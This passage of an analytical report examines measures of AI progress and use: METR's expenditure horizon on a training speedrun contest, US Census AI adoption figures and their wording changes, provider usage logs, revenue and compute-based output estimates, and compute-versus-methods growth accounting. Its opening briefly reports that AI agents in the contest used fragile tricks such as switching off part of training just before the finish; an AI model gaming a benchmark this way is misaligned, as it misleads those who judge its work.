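The contest's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, would have kept changes worth only roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He admired GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data, but called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". Other changes were fragile tricks, such as switching off part of the training just before the finish. METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest, so a horizon of $3,300 is a small contribution.

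The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work, as METR's own comparison shows.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest cost GPT-5.5 is ahead. METR argues that the improvement at the crossing point should be more stable than the budget. Dividing each of Opus 4.8's horizons by the human cost gives an improvement of 0.12% at the lowest cost, 1.3% at the middle one and 1.4% at the highest. METR's argument therefore holds if people's time costs more than METR assumed, which seems likely, but fails if it costs much less. A forecaster would do better to rely on the improvement of about 1% than on the $3,300 figure.

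METR's agents were also wasteful, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a better setup to save money without raising the maximum gain much. A better model might raise it, though. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR tested only older models, not Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* includes some of these newer models. It covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a version of the contest about optimisers, the rules that adjust a model during training. Fable 5's best run closed 82% of the gap that Prime Intellect uses to score models, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. This is a different contest and the scores don't convert into dollars, but a difference that large suggests METR's horizons were out of date within months.

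If models keep improving, an agent's returns on a given problem may eventually stop falling faster than a person's. The two curves would then never cross, and the problem would have no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated. The measure also leaves out the most common arrangement, in which a person works with an agent. A person who supplied the ideas and left the tuning to the agent might achieve more for the same money than either could alone, but testing that would again require an experiment in which some people work without AI.

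## The US Census survey: how many businesses use AI

In the US Census Bureau's latest results, which cover the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of businesses said they had used AI. Other surveys give much higher figures. When the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed business executives in November 2025, their answers implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that use AI. That figure is a percentage of workers rather than firms, but this difference explains only part of the gap.

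### The sample and the question

The Census figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses, divided into six panels of about 200,000. The Bureau sends its questionnaire to one panel every two weeks, so each business receives it every 12 weeks for a year. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), the survey targets nonfarm employers with receipts of at least $1,000, so it excludes self-employed people who have no employees.

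The Bureau began asking about AI in September 2023. Its question asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", and gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. Businesses can answer yes, no or "do not know", and the headline rate is the share of all businesses that answer yes. The headline rate measures only adoption, so a shop that used a chatbot once in the two weeks counts the same as a software company that runs agents all day. Another question asks whether businesses expect to use AI in the next six months.

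About 20,000 businesses reply to each survey, so chance alone should move the national figure by only about half a percentage point, or somewhat more once the Bureau weights the answers. Non-response could matter more, because only about 10% of businesses replied during the winter of 2025–26. Suppose 18% of the businesses that reply say they use AI. If businesses that use AI were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be about 10%, and if they were half as likely, it would be about 31%. A bias that large seems improbable, since most of the questionnaire is about sales, staffing and prices, and an interest in AI gives a business little reason to reply. Still, the Bureau calls the survey experimental.

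Consecutive surveys go to different panels, which adds noise. The national rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between two surveys in early 2026 and was back at 18.9% four weeks later. Even averages can be misread. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of six-survey averages titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". The rate for firms with at least 250 employees had fallen from around 14% to 12% over the summer. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew the chart a year later. By then the Bureau was asking a broader question, and the rate for firms of that size had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

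### Two changes of wording

Under the original question, adoption rose from 3.7% in fall 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), and reached 10% in September. The question was deliberately narrow because the Bureau wanted to capture significant use of AI, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note. But Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group points out that a business that used AI only to write advertisements or sort out its accounts could truthfully answer no.

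In November 2025 the Bureau changed the survey's wording from "in producing goods or services" to "in any of its business functions". The first survey with the new wording found that 17.3% of businesses used AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that the rate stayed between 17% and 20% from December to May. The later figures below come from a table of Census results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

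| Period (two-week surveys by end date) | Wording | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2023 | AI, in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| September 2025 | AI, in producing goods or services | 10% |
| 16 November 2025 | AI, in any business function | 17.3% |
| 19 April 2026 | AI, in any business function | 19.8% |
| 4 October 2026 | AI, in any business function | 24.6% |
| 18 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence", in any business function | 24.2% |
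| 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence", in any business function | 25.0% |

The second change came from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The Bureau has used the new term since 19 October, with a note that SI was formerly called AI. Willison's copy of the question shows that the Bureau also replaced technical examples, such as natural language processing, with everyday uses, including data analysis, marketing, customer service and pricing.

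These two edits could have opposite effects. An unfamiliar name might confuse some people, while more familiar examples might remind others that they use AI. In the first survey after the change, the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share answering no fell from 65.8% to 61.9%, and the share answering yes barely changed. Among businesses that answered yes or no, the share reporting AI use rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Nobody has established that the new wording caused these changes, but a forecaster should treat October 2026 as another break in the series.

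### What a break does to a growth rate

Under the "any business function" wording, adoption grew from 17.3% to 24.6% in 46 weeks, which is 49% a year, or a doubling every 21 months. (Six-survey averages, in which every panel answers once, give 47% a year.) Ignoring the November 2025 change in wording makes growth look about twice as fast, because adoption then appears to rise from 10% to 24.6% in about 13 months, doubling every ten months.

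Multiplying all the old figures by 1.73, the ratio of 17.3 to 10, is not a reliable way to join the two series, because one ratio doesn't suit every kind of business. Allen found that the change of wording raised reported use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, where a firm may use AI in its sales office long before it uses it on the production line. If the mix of uses has changed since 2023, the right ratio for 2023 is different too. The ratio also includes any real growth between September and November.

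It's safer to estimate growth separately on each side of the break, although percentages can be misleading here too. Allen reports that the old measure grew by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in its final year. The new measure's 49% growth is slower in percentage terms, but it gained 7.3 points in less than a year. A share can't exceed 100%, so its percentage growth must eventually fall. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve like the one METR fits to success rates, on which the log-odds rise by a constant amount each year. By that standard the pace has hardly changed, since the log-odds rose by 0.56 in the old measure's final year and have risen at a rate of 0.50 a year under the new one.

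The choice of method makes a large difference to a forecast of when half of American businesses will use AI.

| Method | Pace | Half of businesses by |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new wording joined without adjustment | doubles every 10 months | August 2027 |
| New wording, constant percentage growth | doubles every 21 months | July 2028 |
| New wording, S-shaped curve | log-odds rise by 0.50 a year | end of 2028 |

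The S-shaped curve is the most reasonable of these, though it is based on less than a year of data and assumes that adoption could eventually reach every business.

### Weighting by firms and by employment

The answers to a single survey question can give more than one figure for how much of the economy uses AI. For example, an economy might have 100 firms, most of them small.

| | Firms | Workers | Firms using AI | Workers at those firms |
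|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 workers each | 95 | 950 | 15 | 150 |
| 500 workers each | 5 | 2,500 | 3 | 1,500 |
| Total | 100 | 3,450 | 18 | 1,650 |

Adoption is 18% if every firm counts equally. It is 48% if each firm is weighted by its number of workers, because adopting firms employ 1,650 of the 3,450 workers. If 60% of the workers at adopting firms used AI and nobody else did, a survey of workers would find that 29% use it.

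These measures can also grow at different rates. If one more firm adopts AI, the share of firms, which is the headline Census rate, rises to 19% whatever the firm's size. The employment-weighted share stays at 48% if that firm is small but rises to 62% if it is large.

The real economy is even more lopsided than the example. According to Allen, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms and have 26.6% of the jobs, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% and have 56.2%. Because 57% of firms have fewer than five employees, the headline rate mostly reflects AI use among very small businesses.

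The Bureau published both kinds of figure from an AI supplement that it added to the survey between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses replied to the supplement. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The gap is smaller than in the example because real large firms aren't as far ahead of small ones. In spring 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 60% of the large firms in the example.

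The supplement also supports the decision to broaden the question. Among firms that used AI, the most common functions to use it in were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Production was among the least common. Of these firms, 57% used AI in no more than three functions.

### Which survey answers which question

Allen cites a review by Crane, Green and Soto, who compared 16 surveys and found that estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%. The range has since widened. The highest estimate is from the consulting firm McKinsey, which found that around 88% of businesses used AI in 2025.

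| Survey | Figure | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Census survey, December 2025 | 18% | Share of businesses that use AI |
| Census supplement, weighted by employment | 32% | Share of workers whose employer uses AI |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | 41% | Share of workers who use generative AI for their job |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, language models only | 54% | Share of workers whose employer uses language models |
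| Survey of Business Uncertainty, any AI | 78% | Share of workers whose employer uses any of several AI technologies |
| McKinsey, 2025 | 88% | Share of businesses that use AI, from a paid internet panel |

The Real-Time Population Survey is an online survey of 5,000 to 6,000 people each quarter. Its estimate covers employed adults aged 18 to 64. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* gives the question as "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Atlanta Fed sends to executives, asked about AI in November 2025 and received 1,032 replies.

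Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of businesses that have adopted AI and the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers who use it. He treats the executives' figure as an upper bound on how many workers could have access to AI tools through their employer. The Census rate suits forecasts of AI sales to small businesses, while forecasts of effects on jobs should start from the workers' survey or the employment-weighted rate. McKinsey's figure is hard to use for either purpose, because the organiser of a paid internet panel can't easily verify that respondents are executives.

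Changes over time in worker surveys need the same care as those in the Census series. Exame's *Pesquisa do Fed mostra que uso de IA generativa no trabalho subiu* (2026) gives worker use as 45% in May 2026, up from 33% in August 2024. But Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports on the same survey, gives 40.5% in August 2026, no higher than in November 2025. A fall of more than four points in three months is larger than sampling error would usually produce with this many respondents. Either fewer people used AI at work over the summer or the two figures use different definitions, and extrapolating from either figure would be unwise until we know which explanation is right.

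### Where the gap between firms and workers comes from

For two years researchers puzzled over why so many workers said they used AI when so few firms did. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) argues that the gap arose mostly because the Census question asked only about using AI in production. It draws on evidence from Europe, where the main business survey lists eight AI technologies and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose. Only about 21% of EU firms that use AI use it in production. Across Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose averages five times the share using it in production. If the same ratio held in the United States, the 7% of firms that reported using AI in production in early 2025 would imply that 34% used it for some purpose.

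The Bureau then changed its question, and the rate went to 17%, half the rate expected from the European pattern. The St. Louis Fed suggests that a general question with a few examples still misses uses that a list of technologies would bring to mind. This is plausible, since the Bureau's supplements have found higher rates with more detailed questions. European ratios may also not apply to American firms. The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but the St. Louis Fed rules this out as an explanation because leaving them out of the American data makes little difference.

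The supplement's employment-weighted figure lets us roughly divide up the 31-percentage-point gap between the old Census measure (10%) and the workers' survey (41%). Broadening the question raised the Census figure to 18%, which accounts for 8 points, including a little real growth. Weighting by employment raised it to 32%, which accounts for another 14 points and leaves 9. The split would differ somewhat if we could apply the weights before the change of wording, but weighting seems to matter more than the St. Louis Fed's emphasis on the question implies.

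Some of the remaining 9 points come from workers whose employers don't count their use of AI. The supplement asked separately whether workers use AI in their tasks, and 23% of firms, or 41% weighted by employment, said they do. Only 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function, so at least 5% of firms, or 9% weighted by employment, have workers who use AI but don't count as users themselves. These businesses knew about the use, since they reported it on the same form, but the person filling in the form didn't regard an employee's use of a chatbot as the firm's use of AI.

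Some businesses probably also told the Census Bureau that their workers don't use AI when some of them do. If firms where anyone uses AI employ 41% of workers, the share of workers who use it should be well below 41%, unless everyone at those firms does. Yet 41% of workers say they use it. Underreporting by businesses is the simplest explanation, though the surveys also cover somewhat different people, since the workers' survey includes the self-employed and government staff. People who are comfortable with technology may also be more willing to answer online surveys.

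Allen doubts that employees' use of AI without management's knowledge is still a major reason surveys differ, because executives themselves report such high rates of use. His argument works for the executives' survey but is less convincing for the Census survey, where the person answering may know little about what colleagues do. At the end of 2025, about 10% to 11% of Census respondents chose "do not know".

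### Why executives give higher figures

The 60-point gap between the Census survey's 18% and the executives' 78% is harder to explain. Allen thinks the most important cause is that the two surveys count different units and sample different firms. Large firms use AI more, and the executives' survey includes many more of them. But the supplement's results, which the Bureau released a month after he wrote, suggest that these differences explain less of the gap than he thought. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the Census figure by 14 points, about a quarter of the gap.

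We can also check this by giving the Census results the same mix of firm sizes as the executives' survey. Allen reports that, without any weighting, 69.4% of the executives said their firm used AI. Firms with at least 250 employees made up 27% of that sample, compared with 2% of the Census replies. With Willison's rates from October 2026, the reweighted Census figure is about 30%. That is less than half of 69.4%, even though the rates are almost a year newer than the executives' answers, which should raise the Census figure.

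The list of technologies may account for more. The Atlanta Fed asked executives about seven categories, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and image processing. A manufacturer with robots on its production line could report using robotics and still answer no to a general question about AI. Counting only language models lowers the executives' figure from 78% to 54%, so up to 24 percentage points could come from the other categories.

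That would leave a gap of about 22 points, between 32% and 54%. Executives may know more than whoever fills in the Census form. They may also count more casual uses of AI, whereas businesses may still read the Census question as being about serious use because it once asked about production. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to say they use AI, although they may have underreported it early on, when companies worried about security. No survey so far separates these explanations. Census respondents' lack of knowledge can't explain the whole gap, because counting everyone who answered "do not know" as using AI would raise the rate to only about 29% of firms.

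Selection effects explain some of the highest figures for small firms. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of 2,473 business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme used AI in August 2026. Owners who seek out a business course are not typical, so this figure applies to the programme's alumni and not to small businesses in general. The US Chamber of Commerce's 2026 survey of small businesses put the figure at 66%, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). In the Census results for early October, the rate was between 21% and 24% in every size group below 50 employees.

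### Official figures from other countries

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is Britain's nearest official equivalent. ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026) reports that 32% of UK businesses used at least one AI technology, up from 16% a year earlier. Among larger firms, the figure was 52%. Only 14% of businesses considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations.

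British businesses aren't necessarily ahead of American ones. The wording "at least one AI technology" is closer to the European approach of asking about a list, which may produce more yes answers than the Census question. A doubling in one year is also much faster than the American rate of about 49%. Before using it as a growth rate, a forecaster should check that the 2025 and 2026 surveys used the same question and covered the same kinds of firm.

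Executives in other countries also report more AI use than official surveys find. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The Atlanta Fed's questions were part of that project. Since the sample includes British and German firms, the high figures are unlikely to be only a product of how the Census Bureau words its question.

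The figures are closer when surveys use similar wording. *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (Bryan, Sood and Johnston, 2025) found that 12.2% of businesses reported using AI to produce goods or deliver services in the second quarter of 2025. In the US survey, which used nearly the same phrase, the figure was 9.7% that August.

AI use among workers is also hard to compare across countries. The St. Louis Fed says American workers are more likely than Europeans to use AI in their jobs. But Cyprus Mail's *AI use at work doubles in two years, ECB survey finds* (2026) reports that 52% of workers in a European Central Bank survey of 11 euro-area countries used AI in 2026, up from 26% in 2024. The 52% is higher than either recent American figure. However, the American survey measured the use of generative AI rather than AI in general, so we can't tell from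 the two surveys which workers use AI more.

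## Usage logs, revenue and computing power: how much AI is used

The Census survey measures whether businesses use AI but not how much, so its count of businesses using AI can stay almost the same while the amount of use multiplies. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic's existing customers spent nine times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as they had a year earlier. A yes-or-no survey would miss all of that growth, because these customers were already using AI in 2025.

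Individuals also tend to use AI more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people on individual plans sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of kinds of task is cumulative, so it cannot fall.

Better evidence of how heavily AI is used comes from the conversation and payment records of companies that sell it, and from estimates of the computing power it consumes.

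### What the conversation logs contain

Anthropic (2026) published the latest edition of its Economic Index in June. Earlier editions each drew on a seven-day sample of conversations, while this one samples conversations every day. Claude classifies the conversations. For the January *Anthropic Economic Index report*, it answered set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether a conversation was for work, study or personal use.

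Daily sampling matters because use varies with the day of the week and the time of year. Personal conversations made up about 35% of the total on weekdays and nearly 50% at weekends. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, so a sample from that week alone would have been a poor guide to the rest of the year.

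In chat and Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products, 93% of conversations produced something Claude could classify. The most common results were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

These percentages give equal weight to a two-line answer and a day's programming. Anthropic also measured work conversations in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Building an app typically used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and an explanation used about a fifth as many, so one app used roughly as many tokens as 15 explanations. Counting messages can be even more misleading. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The chat user therefore looks far more active, although the Claude Code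 user handed over more of the work.

OpenAI's logs cover a larger and less technical group of users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total to more than 70% by July 2025. The number of work messages also grew, but more slowly. According to OpenAI's summary of the same research, *How people are using ChatGPT*, users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40%, and did neither in 11%.

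OpenAI now updates these figures regularly. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), the October release used a sample of one million messages a month from adults on individual plans. A language model labels each message using the earlier conversation as context. It classified 32.2% of messages in September 2026 as work-related, meaning that they seemed "likely to be related to doing some work/employment", in the wording of OpenAI's published question. Practical guidance was the largest topic, at 28.1%. Writing had fallen to 21.4% from 34.1% in July 2024, though the amount of writing may still have grown because total use has risen so much.

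Usage trends are uncertain even within one company's data on one product. Chatterji and colleagues found that information-seeking rose from 14% to 24% of use in the year after July 2024. OpenAI's newer series, which uses the same classifier prompts, shows a rise from 16.7% to 18.3% over about the same period. The older series took one message from each conversation, whereas the newer one samples messages, which could make one series consistently higher than the other. But the older series starts lower and ends higher, so a constant difference can't explain the gap. Search Engine Journal found no explanation in OpenAI's release. Depending on the series, a forecaster could conclude that information-seeking's share of use grew by about 70% or about 10%.

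### What each provider cannot see

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that the data probably understates business and technical use. This helps explain why programming makes up only 2.8% of classified French work messages in Clubic's *Ce que les Français demandent vraiment à ChatGPT au travail* (2026). On Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other companies' software call its models, software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take with tools. Neither number estimates programming's share of all AI use. Anthropic's figure also counts each action separately, so one long coding job can count hundreds of times.

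Anthropic can't reliably link API requests into sessions, and it doesn't know what customers' software does with the results. Anthropic and OpenAI can each see only the use of their own products. If someone moves from ChatGPT to Claude, OpenAI sees use fall and Anthropic sees it rise, though total use may not have changed.

Comparisons between countries are also limited when they rely on one company's data. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* (2026) describes an Anthropic index that divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Australia scores 6.40, Uruguay 1.89 and Brazil 0.96. People in a low-scoring country may use little AI, or they may prefer another company's. Because the index compares shares, every country could double its use without any score changing.

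### The 42-minute turn

One of the most useful measurements from usage logs is how long agents work before they stop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed "turns" in Claude Code, each lasting from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes.

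METR's first estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. The horizon is measured in human working time, whereas Anthropic timed the agent itself, so a 42-minute turn doesn't mean that people use only a seventh of what the model can do. If an agent works six times as fast as a person, for example, a 42-minute turn covers 4 hours 12 minutes of human work. A model twice as fast would finish the same job in 21 minutes, so turns can get shorter because models improve.

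The time horizon is also defined at a set success rate, while a long turn can end in failure. The 99.9th percentile of turn length depends on who is using the product and how they use it. Anthropic suggests that the longest turns became shorter partly because Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with about 750.

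Anthropic concludes that people give models less freedom than the models could handle. The gap between 42 minutes and five hours doesn't support this, because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the figures aren't directly comparable. The steady lengthening of the longest turns is better evidence, since better models alone should have produced a jump at each release. It is still only suggestive, because the mix of users and tasks was also changing.

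### User counts and revenue

The best-known figures on AI use come from company announcements.

| Company | Latest figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 billion weekly users, September 2026 | Users of all its products | How much each person uses them |
| Google | 1 billion monthly users, October 2026 | Users of the Gemini app | How often they return |
| Anthropic | $17 billion in revenue, third quarter of 2026 | What customers paid | Free use and use by its own staff |

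The two user counts add up to 2.2 billion, but this isn't the number of people who use AI, because the counts cover different periods and anyone who uses both companies' products is counted twice. The period matters because some people use an app only occasionally. For example, if 400 million people use an app every week and another 600 million open it on one day a month, it has 1 billion monthly users. Only about 140 million of the occasional users open it in any given week, so it has about 540 million weekly users.

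It also takes little to count as a user. In OpenAI's published adoption data, one message in seven days is enough. Even figures from the same company need to be compared carefully. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) gave OpenAI's user total as "more than one billion" three weeks before the company announced 1.2 billion, and the difference may be mostly rounding.

Revenue reflects intensity of use better than user counts do, because customers who use more usually pay more. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls it the hardest measure to game. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 12-fold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion, while the user counts for ChatGPT and Gemini grew about 1.5-fold. If the ninefold rise in spending applies to all of Anthropic's 2025 customers, they would account for about $12.6 billion of the $17 billion. Most of the growth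 would then have come from heavier use and price changes, and the rest from new customers.

One company's growth is a poor guide to the whole industry, since some of it comes from taking business from rivals. Todd estimated in early 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and asked whether Anthropic would slow down once it had caught up. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, which compounds to 4.7-fold a year, much closer to OpenAI's rate. That is only one quarter, but it is a reason not to extrapolate from the year in which Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold. Todd had to leave Gemini out of his industry total because Google doesn't report Gemini's revenue separately.

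Revenue figures leave out some very heavy use of AI. Anthropic pays nothing for its own staff's use of Claude, but values it at the prices customers pay. According to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, this value overtook the company's monthly staff costs, excluding stock awards, in April 2026. It grew more than 250-fold between January and September, or roughly one doubling a month. Customer prices are a generous measure, since staff might use Claude far less if they had to pay them. Still, a forecaster who relied on revenue would miss this growth, and it's happening at a company where AI could speed up AI research.

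### Estimating output from electricity and prices

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) use a method that includes both free and internal use. They start with the electricity that American AI data centres consume, then use the chips' power ratings and the mix of chips installed to work out how many hours each type ran. They multiply those hours by a rental price to get what the computing power would have cost to rent, whoever owned it. This total was $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, growing by about 144% a year.

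That estimate is in current dollars, and a dollar buys more AI each year. To adjust for this, we divide the growth in spending by the change in price. Suppose spending doubles from $100 to $200 while the price of completing a task to a fixed standard falls from $10 to $1. The number of tasks bought rises from 10 to 200, so adjusted output grows by 1,900% while spending grows by 100%.

The result is very sensitive to what we assume about the price.

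| Assumption about the second year | Tasks bought | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|
| Every task costs a tenth as much | 200 | 20-fold |
| Half the money goes to models whose price hasn't changed | 110 | 11-fold |
| Tokens cost a tenth as much, but each task needs 2.2 times as many | 91 | 9-fold |
| Prices haven't changed | 20 | 2-fold |

Korinek and McKelvey adjust for longer answers. Their price data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and track the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance. The price per token fell by about 97% a year, or 35-fold. Because answers to benchmark questions also became 2.2 times longer each year, the price of a given result fell by 94% a year, or 16-fold.

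The growth estimate assumes that companies divide computing power evenly between running finished models (inference) and developing new ones, because there was little data on the actual split. Spending on inference grew 2.45-fold a year, and multiplying by 16 gives 39-fold growth in output. For development, a threefold rise in physical computing power and a nearly threefold gain in the efficiency of training methods together give about ninefold growth. The average of the two is 24-fold, which is the source of the headline figure of more than 2,000% a year.

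The price adjustment therefore accounts for most of the headline growth. Without it, use of finished models grew 2.45-fold. The adjustment assumes that when a benchmark score becomes 16 times cheaper to achieve, a dollar buys 16 times as much output. Korinek and McKelvey say the link between benchmark performance and economic value is uncertain, but argue that growth would be extraordinary even if they had somewhat overstated the improvement.

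That is fair as a claim about volume, but the adjusted figure is a poor measure of value. Korinek and McKelvey also estimate an "AI GDP", the output of the AI sector minus inputs such as electricity and labour. In current prices it was $251 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. In 2023 prices it was $31 trillion, about as much as the US economy produces in a year. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. People ran many of those tasks only because they had become cheap, so these tasks were probably worth little more than they cost.

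The price index may also exaggerate the saving for typical customers, who don't always choose the cheapest model that reaches a given score. In Anthropic's June data, 54% of Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model. These customers were paying for better performance, and a price index for older levels of performance is a poor measure of how much the better performance was worth to them.

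The spending estimate also has weaknesses. To check it, Korinek and McKelvey made a separate estimate from worldwide chip sales. They consider the two consistent after allowing for geography, but the worldwide estimate grew by 291% in 2024, twice the American rate. They also held the rental price of each type of chip constant, although Todd reports that rents usually fall by about 30% a year and had risen by 30% in four months in early 2026. Growth in spending or physical computing power is still a better starting point than the adjusted figure for forecasting demand for data centres. Neither measures how much AI adds to the rest of the economy.

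### From use to economic effect

A log can show that someone asked ChatGPT to correct a report, but not whether the correction was good, whether anyone read the report, or how long the work would have taken without ChatGPT. To find an economic effect, researchers would need to follow the work after the conversation ends and compare it with similar work done with less AI.

Counting finished work is a step in that direction. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an internal Anthropic study in which lawyers processed more contracts, accounts staff handled more invoices and salespeople closed more deals as they used more AI. But a company whose revenue grows twelvefold in a year will have more contracts and invoices to process anyway. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the increase came from AI.

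Anthropic has linked its usage logs to other information. For its June report, it matched usage records to survey answers from about 9,700 users, 86% of whom said AI made them faster. The sample left out infrequent users, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. METR's trial also showed how wrong people can be about their own speed. Linking the logs to firms' sales, payroll and hours would be much more informative, especially if similar firms had gained access to the same tools at different times.

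For now, firms' spending on AI is a rough guide to what they expect to gain from it. Jellyfish, a company that sells tools to software teams, found that its customers' spending on coding agents had risen tenfold since the start of 2026 and reached about 2% of their development costs, according to Inc. Russia. Output would need to rise by only about 2% to cover that spending, so the true gain could be 3% or 50%. Inc. Russia also reports that venture-backed companies account for most of the growth in spending on tokens, and that most Fortune 500 companies have yet to see a noticeable effect.

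## Compute or better methods: explaining the growth in capability

Training a model with more computing power usually makes it more capable. So do better methods, which get more out of the same amount of computing. Forecasters want to know how much each has contributed, because one could slow down while the other continues. Training compute depends on chips, electricity and money. It is less clear what limits the discovery of better methods, though compute may be one of the limits.

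### Growth accounting

Let C be a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. Let A be the efficiency of the methods and data compared with some base year, so that A is 2 if a developer can now reach the same capability with half the compute. Their product is effective compute:

E = A × C

Effective compute (E) is the efficiency of methods (A) multiplied by training compute (C), so log E = log A + log C, and each factor's share of the growth is its share of the summed logarithms of the yearly growth rates. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Together,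 these estimates imply that effective compute grows 24.6-fold a year. The natural logarithms are 1.79 for methods and 1.41 for compute, so methods account for 56% of the growth and compute for 44%.

To get the sixfold figure, Ho and colleagues estimated how much compute helps when the methods stay the same, using three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. On the paper's original scale, where GPT-5 scores 2.65, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units for each unit of log compute. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, of which 0.297 remained after subtracting the effect of extra compute. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6.

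The answer depends on which Llama family we use.

| Family | Gain per unit of log compute | Yearly gain from methods | Yearly efficiency gain | Methods' share of 0.55 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 55% |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 73% |

If compute helps less, methods must have contributed more of the growth. The efficiency gain varies fivefold across the table, but methods' share ranges only from about half to three quarters. Ho and colleagues' full range is wider, with methods adding 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or roughly 20% to 90% of the total.

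### How the estimates have changed

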